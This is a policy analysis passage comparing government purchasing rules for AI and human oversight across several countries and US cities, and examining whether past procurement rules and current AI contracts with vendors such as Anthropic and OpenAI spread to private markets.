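Britain's main purchasing notice on AI is Procurement Policy Note 017, which the Cabinet Office issued in February 2025 to fit a new procurement law. It replaced a similar note from 2024 and is mostly about transparency. Central government buyers can ask whether a bidder used AI to write its bid and whether it plans to use AI to deliver the service, and the note includes sample questions. If a buyer learns that a contractor will use AI to assess claims, it can add terms on human review, but the note doesn't require it to.

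The government covers human control in separate guidance, its AI Playbook, also from February 2025. The fourth of the playbook's ten principles for officials is that they have "meaningful human control at the right stages". The playbook says people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, but it doesn't specify how much checking makes control meaningful. Green found the same gap in every policy that used the word "meaningful".

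Britain does better on disclosure. Central departments have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The standard form has questions about how people review the tool's output, what training they get and how someone can appeal. Das and colleagues found these subjects missing from Canada's register. Departments can still answer vaguely, but omissions are easier to notice when the form has a question on the subject.

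From 2015 to 2019, an Australian welfare program known as Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, then demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of them. The method was unlawful, and many people owed nothing. OMB's memoranda would not cover software like this because it did not learn from data. Canada's directive probably would, because the averaging replaced an official's judgment about whether there was a debt.

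Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technology policy for the national government, offers model AI clauses that agencies can choose to include in their contracts. The clauses cover both services that sellers provide using AI and AI systems that agencies buy, and they include terms on human oversight. The DTA's policy on responsible AI use is mandatory for most of the national government, and its second version took effect in December 2025. That policy mainly places duties on agencies, such as naming officials who are accountable for AI, so a vendor must provide human oversight only if its contract requires it.

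### The GovAI Coalition's shared forms

American cities have less bargaining power and fewer specialists than national governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local and state agencies that San José helped start in 2023, tries to make up for this by sharing documents that any government can copy.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the coalition's two main documents for purchasing. The AI FactSheet is a questionnaire in which vendors report what data the AI learned from, how they tested it, how well it performed, and what they did about fairness and explainability. The Vendor Agreement is an addendum to a city's contract that requires the vendor to prepare a plan for AI incidents, fix problems, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system.

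The terms that Johnson and colleagues list give a city the information and access it would need to oversee the AI, but none of them requires a person to make a decision. The city still has to write its own rule about who decides what. Most cities in the study picked the items they cared about most and didn't plan to adopt the documents whole.

### How AI reaches a city without a formal purchase

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities already used AI they had bought or otherwise acquired, and five couldn't develop their own. In a full purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the bids, and lawyers negotiate a contract. Each of these steps is a chance to ask about human oversight. But a good deal of the AI arrived by a route that skipped some or all of them:

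- **Small purchases.** Below a certain price, employees can often buy a tool with a government purchasing card. Subscriptions to chatbots and transcription tools are usually cheap enough.
- **Free tools and gifts.** Some online tools cost nothing, and universities, foundations and companies donate others. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.
- **Piggybacking.** A city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without adding terms of its own.

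The study doesn't give a percentage for AI acquired this way, and interviews with 19 people couldn't produce a reliable figure. The cities often don't know either. An IT director whom the researchers call Adrian said that below a certain price there was little to "even have visibility of what departments do". The researchers conclude that contract clauses and vendor questionnaires miss the many tools acquired in these ways, because the city accepts the vendor's standard terms.

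Price limits made sense when an expensive project was usually a risky one, but they work badly for AI. A caseworker could paste a family's file into a free chatbot and follow its advice without the city's purchasing department knowing. Adrian recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that might have passed residents' information to the vendor.

Even when cities made a formal purchase, they didn't always question vendors closely. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing whether it might give residents wrong answers. Employees said that vendors often left out basic facts unless someone asked, and staff in cities without AI standards didn't know what to ask. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the product, and three interviewees came to regret the terms when problems appeared. One city found, while struggling to reach its vendor, that its contract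 allowed only five support calls.

Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review by IT staff, which can also cover free and cheap tools. This review works best where all tools go through one system. Hana, an IT analyst, was "pretty confident" that her city would catch any AI because all purchases went through the same software. In another city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the IT office.

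The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Smaller places have fewer lawyers and IT staff, so they are probably in a weaker position than the cities studied. Most of the cities were only starting to write AI rules at the time of the interviews, so practice may have improved since.

Rules about how staff use AI have an advantage over contract terms for human control because they can cover free tools as well as purchased ones. A city could forbid its staff to refuse a benefit on an AI's advice without reading the file, whether the AI is a $2 million system or a free chatbot. Similarly, whether Canada's directive requires a human to decide depends on the kind of decision and its likely effects, however the department got the software. A city would still need the vendor's cooperation to test and monitor the tool, and a free product's standard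 terms are unlikely to promise that.

### California's conditions for vendors

California set its main conditions for vendors of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in a 2023 executive order and 2024 purchasing guidelines. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer and complete a fact sheet about it. The state agency assesses the risk before it signs the contract. In its standard notice to bidders, the state reserves the right to add special terms to the contract or to reject a bid that is too risky. It also warns that a vendor's failure to report generative AI may void the contract.

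That is a stronger threat than most of the instruments above contain, but it enforces only disclosure. A vendor that discloses that its software refuses benefit claims without human review has met the condition, and the agency must decide whether to accept the risk. Like GSA's final clause, the conditions do not cover conventional scoring models, so a vendor could sell one without filling in the fact sheet.

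Under a California law passed in 2024, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits must disclose this and explain how to contact a human employee. The law doesn't require that employee to have any power over the agency's decision.

### The instruments compared

Canada's directive is the only instrument in the table that requires a person to decide individual cases across a whole class of government decisions. Some of the others require that people be able to control the product, and the rest help buyers ask for such a product.

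| Instrument | Binding or optional | What a person must do | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on about 97 federal institutions | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Measures under the Financial Administration Act, in the 2023 text |
| EU model clauses for high-risk AI | Optional; binding on the supplier once in a contract | Nothing in each case; the supplier must make oversight, override and stopping possible | The supplier must correct the system at once; other remedies depend on the main contract |
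| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversee the system, with suitable training and authority; two people must generally confirm remote biometric matches | Fines for providers; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| UK Procurement Policy Note 017 | Guidance for central government buyers, with optional questions | Nothing specific | No penalty of its own; depends on the contract |
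| Australia's model AI clauses | Optional; binding on the seller once in a contract | Depends on the clauses the agency chooses | Depends on the contract |
| GovAI Coalition's FactSheet and Vendor Agreement | Optional; the agreement binds a vendor that signs it | Nothing in each case; the city gets information and a way to monitor and audit | The vendor must fix AI incidents; other remedies depend on the city's contract |
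| California's generative AI conditions | Binding on bidders for state contracts | Nothing in each case; the agency assesses the risk before signing | Failure to disclose may void the contract |

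## When have government purchasing rules changed private markets before?

When Californian cities required green construction for their own buildings, private developers in those cities built green more often too. This is the best-measured case of a purchasing rule influencing private buyers. Federal purchases of cars with airbags and federal rules on accessible software probably had some effect as well, but other laws were pushing companies in the same direction. A recent federal rule on secure software didn't last long enough to show much.

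### How a purchasing rule can reach private buyers

The most direct route is a single product for all customers. The U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility standards, described the vendor's choice in its *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards Economic Assessment* (2000). A company can add the required feature to the product it sells to everyone, make a separate version for the government, or stop selling to the government. If it stays in the government market, it should build one version when keeping two costs more than adding the feature for everyone:

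K > N × c

Here K is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, N is the number of private customers, and c is the yearly cost of giving one customer the feature, minus anything that customer would pay for it.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a vendor sells disability claims software to one agency and 50 private insurers. A second version of the software would cost $400,000 a year to test, update and support. The agency wants its raters to see the evidence behind a score and be able to overrule it. Supporting that feature costs $2,000 per insurer, or $100,000 in total, so the vendor gives it to everyone. The agency also wants to plant wrong scores in the queue to test its raters. Supporting that costs $15,000 per insurer, or $750,000 in total, so the vendor offers it only in a government version. If insurers would pay $10,000 a year each for the testing feature, perhaps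 because they fear lawsuits, the net cost would drop to $250,000 and the vendor would give it to them too.

The government's size matters when the vendor first decides whether the government's business is worth the cost of the cheaper option, but it isn't part of the inequality. If the agency's contract brought in a profit of only $300,000 a year before these costs, the vendor would add the override but would refuse to build the testing feature, or charge more for it. A large private market can make spillover less likely. With 500 insurers instead of 50, the override would cost $1 million to support, and the vendor would do better with two versions.

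The Access Board expected software companies to sell one version to all customers, because writing the code is expensive and each extra copy costs almost nothing. It expected most hardware makers to build separate federal models, since a part such as a private handset adds to the cost of every unit. But a second version of a program can cost very little to create if it is just a setting that the vendor switches off for private customers. The Board noted that consumers who didn't want the accessibility features could turn them off, and an insurer might do the same with an override for AI decisions.

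Government orders can also make a feature cheaper. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) mentions military technologies that needed large defense orders before they became affordable for civilians. But when suppliers can't produce more, government orders can push up the price, and private customers then buy less.

A purchasing rule may also create specialists who can serve private customers. An auditor who has learned to test claims software for an agency can sell the same service to an insurer. This matters most when suppliers won't pay for training until there is demand, and customers won't place orders until there are trained people. A government can break this deadlock by committing to one standard or label. But it can also lock the market into a poor standard, or encourage companies that would otherwise have exceeded the official minimum to stop there.

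Finally, private buyers can copy the government's contract terms. This takes very little effort, but a copied clause may have no effect if the buyer never checks whether the vendor complies.

### Green buildings in California

LEED is a green building certification run by a private nonprofit, the U.S. Green Building Council. Buildings earn points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up a polluted site. During the 2000s, many cities began to require LEED or a similar certification for their own new buildings.

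Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel collected data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 to study what happened to private construction when a city's green building rule covered only government buildings. They excluded seven cities that also imposed green rules on private developers. They then matched 26 cities that had adopted a government-only rule with 180 that had not but were similar in population and in the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how green the residents were. They left out the state's four largest cities because no others were comparable.

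For each year that a rule had been in place, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30 percent increase over the average of 7.4 private registrations per city for the whole period. The cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, which means nearly four additional private registrations for each additional public one. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED accreditation rose by 9.2 a year, or 22 percent, although that estimate is less certain.

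The effect also appeared in cities that had no rule but bordered one that did. Private registrations there were 12 percent higher than in matched cities, and there were about 10 percent more accredited professionals. This makes it less likely that the effect came from cities with a rule giving green projects faster permits, because permit offices in neighboring cities had no obvious reason to do the same.

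Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked mainly by bringing specialists into the market. They found that more accredited professionals led to more private green buildings, and that each private green building led to about three more accredited professionals. This fits the idea that developers and suppliers had been waiting for each other, but doesn't prove it. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, where more people would have wanted green buildings once they knew about them. If the rules had made existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers had less competition. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern.

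The effect is probably real but moderate, and the estimates are less solid than the headline figure suggests. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after each adopted a rule, the increase in private registrations was no longer statistically significant in those cities, though it remained so in neighboring ones. Accreditation in the neighboring cities was already rising faster before the rules took effect. An earlier draft of the study reported that LEED spread "nearly twice as fast" in cities with a rule, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, so the estimate shrank considerably in later versions.

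Conditions were unusually good for government purchasing rules to influence the private market. Governments paid for about 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. An outside body checked each building for about $2,500 in fees, and the owner could hang a plaque in the lobby. Certified buildings also rented for 3 to 5 percent more, which gave developers their own reason to want certification. Legislation can't explain the result, because California's statewide green building rules took effect in August 2009, after the study period.

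Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional buildings used less energy. Other research has found mixed results, partly because LEED emphasizes a building's design more than the energy it uses. Similarly, a purchasing rule for AI could lead more private companies to get certified for human oversight without making their reviewers better at catching mistakes.

### Airbags in the federal fleet

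In the mid-1980s GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags for the federal fleet, when very few cars on sale had them. It ordered 1,500 more in 1987 for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. The Defense Department bought another 300. Even the largest order, the first 5,000, was only about one in every 2,000 new cars sold in the United States in a year.

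The purpose was to show that airbags worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) joined GSA in the purchase and also paid to install airbags in 539 state police cars. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA could legally run these projects as research and encourage other fleet owners to order cars with airbags. Insurance companies, which had an interest in fewer injuries, also bought some of the Tempos.

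The cars did well in crashes. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* covers 112 crashes up to July 1987 in which an airbag deployed. In 103 of them, the driver had minor injuries or none. In a 1989 letter, NHTSA counted 167 such crashes and knew of no case in which an airbag had failed to deploy as designed. These figures don't show how many drivers would have been hurt without airbags, but they helped address the worry that airbags would fail or go off at random. Carmakers and fleet managers could learn from them without buying Tempos themselves.

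It is hard to say how much federal purchases changed the market because safety regulations were changing at the same time. In July 1984, before GSA's 1985-model cars were on the road, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order requiring driver-side airbags or automatic seat belts in all new vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Dole promised to rescind it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that Chrysler made driver-side airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, when the federal deadline was close. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

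Carmakers would have had to improve crash protection even if GSA had never bought a Tempo. But Dole's order let them use automatic belts instead of airbags, and the fleet's good record may have persuaded some to choose airbags. If so, the purchase helped by reducing doubt about a technology that regulators were already pushing. The case is much weaker evidence that a purchase can change an industry by itself.

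### Accessible software under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use, unless this would be an undue burden. A blind employee might need a program that works with screen-reading software. Congress first added the section in 1986, but that version relied on unenforceable guidelines, which agencies applied inconsistently. In 1998 Congress made the duty binding and let people file complaints and lawsuits. The Access Board issued detailed standards in December 2000, and the government then wrote them into its purchasing regulations.

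The argument that companies would sell one accessible version to all customers looked strong for ordinary office software. The Board estimated that accessibility would add 0.4 to 5 percent to the cost of programs that needed changes, compared with 5 to 20 percent for copiers and similar machines. It assumed that companies would spread the cost of the changes, $110 million to $456 million a year, across a $24 billion US market. GSA's records for 1999 show about $1.3 billion in federal software licenses, or 5 to 6 percent of that market, although agencies also bought software in other ways. The Board was less hopeful about programs written specially for the government, because they had few other customers.

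These were predictions, and good measurements of what companies did afterward are scarce. In *Making Federal Information Technology Accessible*, Yukins (2004), a procurement law scholar, wrote that observers who considered the law a success said more companies than ever worried about accessibility because they wanted federal business, and that the resulting improvements had spread to the commercial market. Yukins thought the law had worked less well in practice, because the rules were extremely complicated and many agencies quietly resisted the extra cost. Congress had also never decided whether it wanted to change the whole market or only the government's own technology. Yukins thought support for the law would probably have collapsed if Congress had openly debated the cost of changing the whole market.

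In September 2000, before the final standards came out, the heads of more than 40 technology companies wrote to the president about accessibility. The Board took the letter as one sign that the software industry was adding accessible features faster than the Board had expected. The companies might have been preparing for the federal rule, or they might have added many of these features anyway.

There is better evidence that other organizations copied the standards. In its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2017), the Access Board wrote that many state and local governments, international organizations and private bodies had accessibility standards based on the federal ones. Vendors also use a trade association's standard template to report how accessible their products are. State governments, nonprofits and some private purchasing departments have adopted the template, according to *Introducing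 VPAT 2.0*, a blog post by the accessibility company Microassist.

But the Board itself based its original federal web standards on guidelines from the World Wide Web Consortium, an international body that sets technical standards for the web, and in 2017 it adopted a newer version of them directly. Federal purchasing may therefore not be the reason a private company's website follows the guidelines. The effect of purchasing is also hard to separate from that of other laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers many private businesses, although courts were at first reluctant to apply it to websites, and a separate law requires accessible telephone equipment.

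After 25 years, agencies still ask for accessibility more often than they check that they got it. In GSA's *Findings* (2026), 48 percent of 60 agencies said they "almost always" put the requirements in their invitations to bid, but only 30 percent almost always verified what the vendor delivered, and about a quarter rarely or never did. Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have noticeably more accessible technology in tests. If the government often fails to get the feature it asks for, private customers can't count on getting it when they buy the same product.

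### What remained after firms stopped being contractors

A purchasing rule might also change a company permanently, even if the contract is temporary. Conrad Miller, an economist at Berkeley, tested this by studying Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. It required larger federal contractors to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of qualified local workers. Firms covered by the order employed about a quarter of the US workforce.

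Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used reports that employers filed between 1978 and 2004 to compare workplaces whose firms became federal contractors with workplaces whose firms never did. The Black share of employees was level before a firm's first contract. It rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the next five years, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the firm's last contract, when the affirmative action order no longer applied.

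Miller found that the share rose as much at firms that never won another contract, so former contractors seem unlikely to have been just preparing for their next one. He suggests that the order had led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools and employment agencies, which they had good reason to keep using once they had paid for them. Miller couldn't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers.

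The change stayed within the firms that had held contracts, so this isn't spillover to private buyers. But an AI vendor that builds a way to test human reviewers for an agency might similarly keep it after the contract ends, and then offer it to other customers.

Miller's study also shows how easily researchers can miss a lasting effect. Earlier studies compared current contractors with everyone else, including former contractors that the order had already changed, so they underestimated the order's effect. Comparing government and private versions of an AI product raises the same problem. If the two versions are identical, the purchasing rule may have had no effect, or it may have changed both.

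*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, applied a design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even random audits made no difference. The paper suggests that enforcement was weak, and Miller's figures are consistent with that. By 2001 the government had barred from federal business only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972, and in 2004 it reviewed only about 1 percent of the workplaces the order covered. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

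### Secure software: a rule that ended early

In September 2022, after several serious cyberattacks, OMB issued a memorandum, the same kind of instrument it has used for AI, telling agencies to use only software whose producers had attested that they followed certain secure development practices. The standard attestation form wasn't ready until March 2024 (MeriTalk, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*). OMB rescinded the requirement on January 23, 2026, when the form had been in use for less than two years (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026).

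In theory, this rule's effects should have spread easily to private markets. Writing a second, less careful version of a program for other customers would have been expensive and pointless, so if the rule had made a company improve its practices, all its customers would have benefited.

But it is unclear whether the attestation requirement made many companies improve their security. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the requirement wasn't especially burdensome because any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the standards already. Companies with poor security had more to change, but they could easily sign without changing anything because buyers can't see how a vendor wrote its code. OMB complained that the process "prioritized compliance over genuine security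 investments". The administration had political reasons to criticize a Biden policy, but Lipner's account also suggests that many companies signed without changing much.

The rule also had a weak legal footing. The Biden administration had planned to write the attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which would have made it harder to remove. The Trump administration dropped that plan before it rescinded the memoranda, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Individual agencies may still ask for the form. Morrison Foerster expects that replacing one process with many separate requests will create more uncertainty for vendors (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). The change also gives private buyers much less reason to treat the form as a common standard.

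### What favored spread

| Case | Government's share of the market | Could a buyer see and cheaply check the feature? | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green buildings | About 26 percent of maintenance and repair construction | Yes, an outside body certified it | Statewide rules from 2009, after the study period |
| Airbags | About one new car in 2,000 | Yes, and crash records showed whether it worked | A federal safety rule from 1984, then a 1991 statute |
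| Accessible software | 5 to 6 percent of US PC software | Partly, but vendors usually reported on themselves | Section 508 is itself a statute, and other laws covered some private products |
| Affirmative action | Contractors employed about a quarter of the workforce | Workforce figures yes, good-faith effort no | The Civil Rights Act of 1964 already banned discrimination by most employers |
| Secure software | No reliable figure | No, a buyer saw only a signed form | No general US law on secure development |

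The government's share doesn't explain much by itself. GSA bought very few cars, but it bought them when people doubted a new technology and its fleet could supply evidence. Contractors employed a quarter of the workforce, yet the order had no measurable effect once enforcement weakened. It seems to matter more whether someone other than the vendor can check the feature, and whether private customers gain from having it. Developers got higher rents from green buildings, and insurers could expect to pay for fewer injuries. Timing also helped in California, where LEED was just becoming the leading standard and suppliers had not yet committed to it.

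Successes also get more attention than failures, so even this short list probably makes purchasing rules look more powerful than they are. Simcoe and Toffel chose California because it had the most green building policies, and people remember the Tempos because every car now has airbags. If vendors meet a federal requirement with a separate government version, or sign a form and change nothing, economists have little to study. The Census paper on affirmative action is an exception, but it followed up an earlier positive result. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings to markets where the government buys little, the product brings buyers few direct benefits, or the technology is already mature.

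The features for human control over AI that are most likely to spread are those a vendor can build once and a customer can try out, such as an override button or a log of what an agent did. Careful human review is much less likely to spread because the vendor can't supply it and outsiders can't easily see whether it happens.

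## Are AI purchasing rules reaching private markets?

Some advisers now tell private companies to copy GSA's AI clause, but it isn't clear that any company has done so. The clause became mandatory for new federal contracts only on October 19, 2026, and companies that renew their software contracts annually may not have had a chance to use it yet. The best-documented effect on private buyers so far came from the government's ban on Claude, which made some of Anthropic's business customers hold back.

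### Advice to copy, and signs of copying

Zava gives the most specific advice, in a blog post on what private buyers should ask for at their next renewal. Zava recommends notice of model changes, the right to test the product, and GSA's terms for the end of a contract. Those terms require the vendor to permanently delete the customer's data and anything built from it, such as a model adjusted with that data, and to document the deletion in writing. Zava does not assume that private buyers have GSA's bargaining power, and doesn't mention any contract that already contains these terms.

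Lawyers have also described OMB's 2025 memoranda as useful guidance for companies that don't sell to the government. When the memoranda came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told IAPP that companies would treat the federal position as a guidepost, because they would have to build products that met the government's rules to win its business. Dennis Hirsch, who directs a data governance program at Ohio State University's law school, took the memoranda as a sign that responsible AI governance was "not completely out the window". Both were predicting how companies would react.

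A signed private contract or an industry template containing GSA's terms would be much stronger evidence. Companies usually keep their contracts confidential, so copying could become fairly common before outsiders noticed. Still, a private contract that repeated GSA's 30-day and 15-day trial periods for new models and its seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes would almost certainly have taken them from GSA. A general promise of "human oversight" would be very weak evidence of copying, since the EU's model clauses and many companies' own policies contain one.

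Changes to products are harder to interpret. A vendor might give every customer a log of what its AI agent did because GSA asked for one, because private customers wanted it, or because its own engineers needed it to find bugs. For example, Anthropic's automated check on its coding agent changed how thousands of private users supervise AI, and the company justified it with its own experiments. It is still unknown whether any vendor has changed its commercial product because of the GSA clause.

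State laws are also hard to attribute to the federal memoranda. IAPP reported in 2025 that the memoranda could become blueprints for states, but it also said that several states, including California, Kentucky, Texas, Vermont and Virginia, had already acted on their own governments' use of AI. Colorado went further in 2024 and passed a law covering private companies whose AI is a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. As passed, the law required impact assessments and, where technically feasible, human review on appeal. OMB had issued M-24-10, which contained similar safeguards, less than two months earlier.

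Colorado may have borrowed from OMB, but it did not use OMB's "principal basis" test. Both texts also refer to a voluntary risk framework that NIST, the federal standards agency, published in 2023, and this shared source could explain much of the resemblance. The framework is a form of federal influence, but it isn't a purchasing rule. Colorado later postponed its law.

### Private customers and the ban on Claude

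In March 2026, Anthropic's executives told a court that some private customers had pulled back in response to the government's measures against the company. Talks worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions had run into trouble, and another customer had paused a $15 million contract, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). A financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

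These buyers changed their purchases because of a change in what the government would buy. But the pressure worked against human control, since the department had acted against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other vendors could reasonably conclude that they might lose private customers as well as federal ones if they kept such limits.

This evidence calls for caution. The executives were asking the court to stop the measures, so they had a strong reason to emphasize the damage. Some customers may also have been reacting to Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, which went well beyond an ordinary purchasing rule.

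The damage was also small next to Anthropic's growth. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research page that draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts revenue at $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second. Sales might have grown faster without the ban, but a vendor in a booming market can evidently survive a serious fight with its federal customer.

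### Separate versions for the government

A vendor with a separate government version of its product can meet a federal condition in that version without changing its commercial product. Google sells agencies Gemini for Government, GSA lists its agreement with OpenAI as ChatGPT for Government, and Anthropic built Claude Gov for defense and intelligence agencies.

Versions of an AI product with different names may still run the same software. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's federal discount applies across its ChatGPT models, including those in environments authorized by FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for security. Much of the difference between versions may therefore be in where a model runs and which settings and terms come with it. But an oversight feature can be one of those settings, so a vendor that turns on step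 summaries for agencies could leave them off for insurers.

Separate versions also give a vendor less reason to offer a feature to everyone. A company that keeps a government version to meet security rules has already paid most of the cost of having a second version, so restricting one more feature to that version may add very little.

Limits on use can differ between versions too. Private customers did not get Anthropic's looser military rules just because the Pentagon had them.

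GSA's revisions made it easier for companies to keep government products separate from commercial ones. According to Jenner (2026), the March draft appeared to apply to commercial AI providers that merely supported GSA's contractors. A lab in that position might have had to change the service it sold to everyone. The final clause is mostly limited to products bought for the government, but it covers office software with LLM features, which millions of private employees also use. If the clause leads a company to change a product for all its customers, office software is a likely candidate.

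GSA's AI terms may reach other governments before they reach companies. OpenAI's agreement is open to state, local and tribal governments, and it lists those terms among its conditions. A small city that bought through the agreement might get protections it could not have negotiated alone.

### What share of revenue comes from the government

The largest AI labs earn a small part of their revenue from federal business. In the March filings, Anthropic expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. Its total run rate, which projects current revenue over a full year, had just passed $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Fortune (2026) compared the company's canceled Pentagon contract with its expected revenue for the year, and TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* made a similar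 comparison for OpenAI.

| Government business | Amount | Company total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all public-sector customers | Just over $500 million expected in 2026 | $19 billion run rate in March 2026 | About 2.6% |
| Anthropic, Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | At least $18 billion expected in 2026 | About 1.1% |
| OpenAI, one government award | $200 million | $25 billion run rate in early 2026, according to rumor | 0.8% |

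The first row is the most useful because it covers all government customers, although some of them may be states or cities. The other two rows each count a single award, and a contract's maximum value isn't the same as a year's revenue.

The government's share of Anthropic's revenue has probably fallen since March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The public-sector figure of half a billion dollars is less than three days' revenue at that rate. Sacra estimates that the annual run rate reached $80 billion in October, which would make the government's share 0.6 percent. Public-sector sales may have grown too, so the share could be higher. Sacra also reports that no single customer supplied more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months, but the government's total share could exceed that if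 Anthropic counts each agency or reseller separately.

The government has more influence than these percentages suggest, because its contractors also buy from AI vendors. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the measures could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 if customers interpreted them broadly. Even $2 billion would have been about 11 percent of the $18 billion that Fortune cited. But the government got that leverage by threatening the vendor's other business, whereas an ordinary clause requiring better logs puts only the federal contract at risk.

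Smaller vendors may respond differently. A firm that sells claims software to one agency and a few dozen insurers could lose much of its income if the agency left, so it would work hard to meet the agency's conditions and could then offer the same features to the insurers. A firm that sells only to agencies would comply just as readily but would have no private customers to offer them to. Spillover is therefore more likely among mid-sized vendors with both public and private customers than among the famous labs.

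### AI for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates prices for the whole government, began supplying AI almost free. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged $0.47 per agency, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* that GSA put the savings from OneGov at more than $1.6 billion by August 2026. GSA calculates such savings against list prices, so agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have paid full price.

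Prices this low can weaken a buyer's bargaining position. If 24 large agencies had each paid OpenAI $1, the company would have earned $24, and any one agency could have withheld only $1 by canceling. Federal employees were also getting used to the product and building their work around it, which made leaving more expensive every month.

But vendors still had reasons to want the business. Anthropic expected its public-sector sales to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years, and TBR argues that Anthropic's loss of defense work made OpenAI the default substitute, which should bring OpenAI more government business later. A company that gives its product away to win future sales could lose those sales if an agency turns it down.

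The newer deals involve substantial spending. OpenAI's agreement, which GSA expected to start on October 1, 2026, gives governments 50 percent off usage through the end of 2028. Anthropic's gives federal agencies 40 percent off (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can move its spending if a vendor refuses an oversight feature, provided its staff can manage the switch.

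Nothing public shows that GSA traded weaker AI terms for lower prices, though people might suspect it because GSA announced the OpenAI discount in the same month that it finished softening the AI clause. GSA attached its AI terms to the OpenAI deal despite the discount. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the changes to the clause would "improve commercial workability", and many of them answered reasonable objections, such as the objection to banning every foreign component. The low prices may have weakened the government's bargaining position, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

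GSA did use its bargaining power to get protection against paying more than OpenAI's favored customers and to require OpenAI to supply data on usage and savings. An agency could use similar bargaining power to ask for a way to test its reviewers with planted errors.

### The preference for commercial products

A 1994 law directs agencies to prefer commercial products, roughly those that vendors also sell to the public. OMB renewed this directive in memorandum M-26-12 on April 17, 2026, because more than two-thirds of the contract spending reported for fiscal 2024 had gone to noncommercial products and services. Agencies now have to report recent noncommercial awards and, for those above $10 million, explain why a commercial product wouldn't have met the need, according to SmallGovCon's *OMB Continues Push for Commercial Products and Services* (2026). They also need a procedure for reviewing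 planned noncommercial awards.

This preference helps federal conditions spread in one way. If an agency and an insurer buy the same claims software, any improvement the agency obtains is already in the product the insurer uses. If the system were built only for the agency, even excellent controls might not reach private customers.

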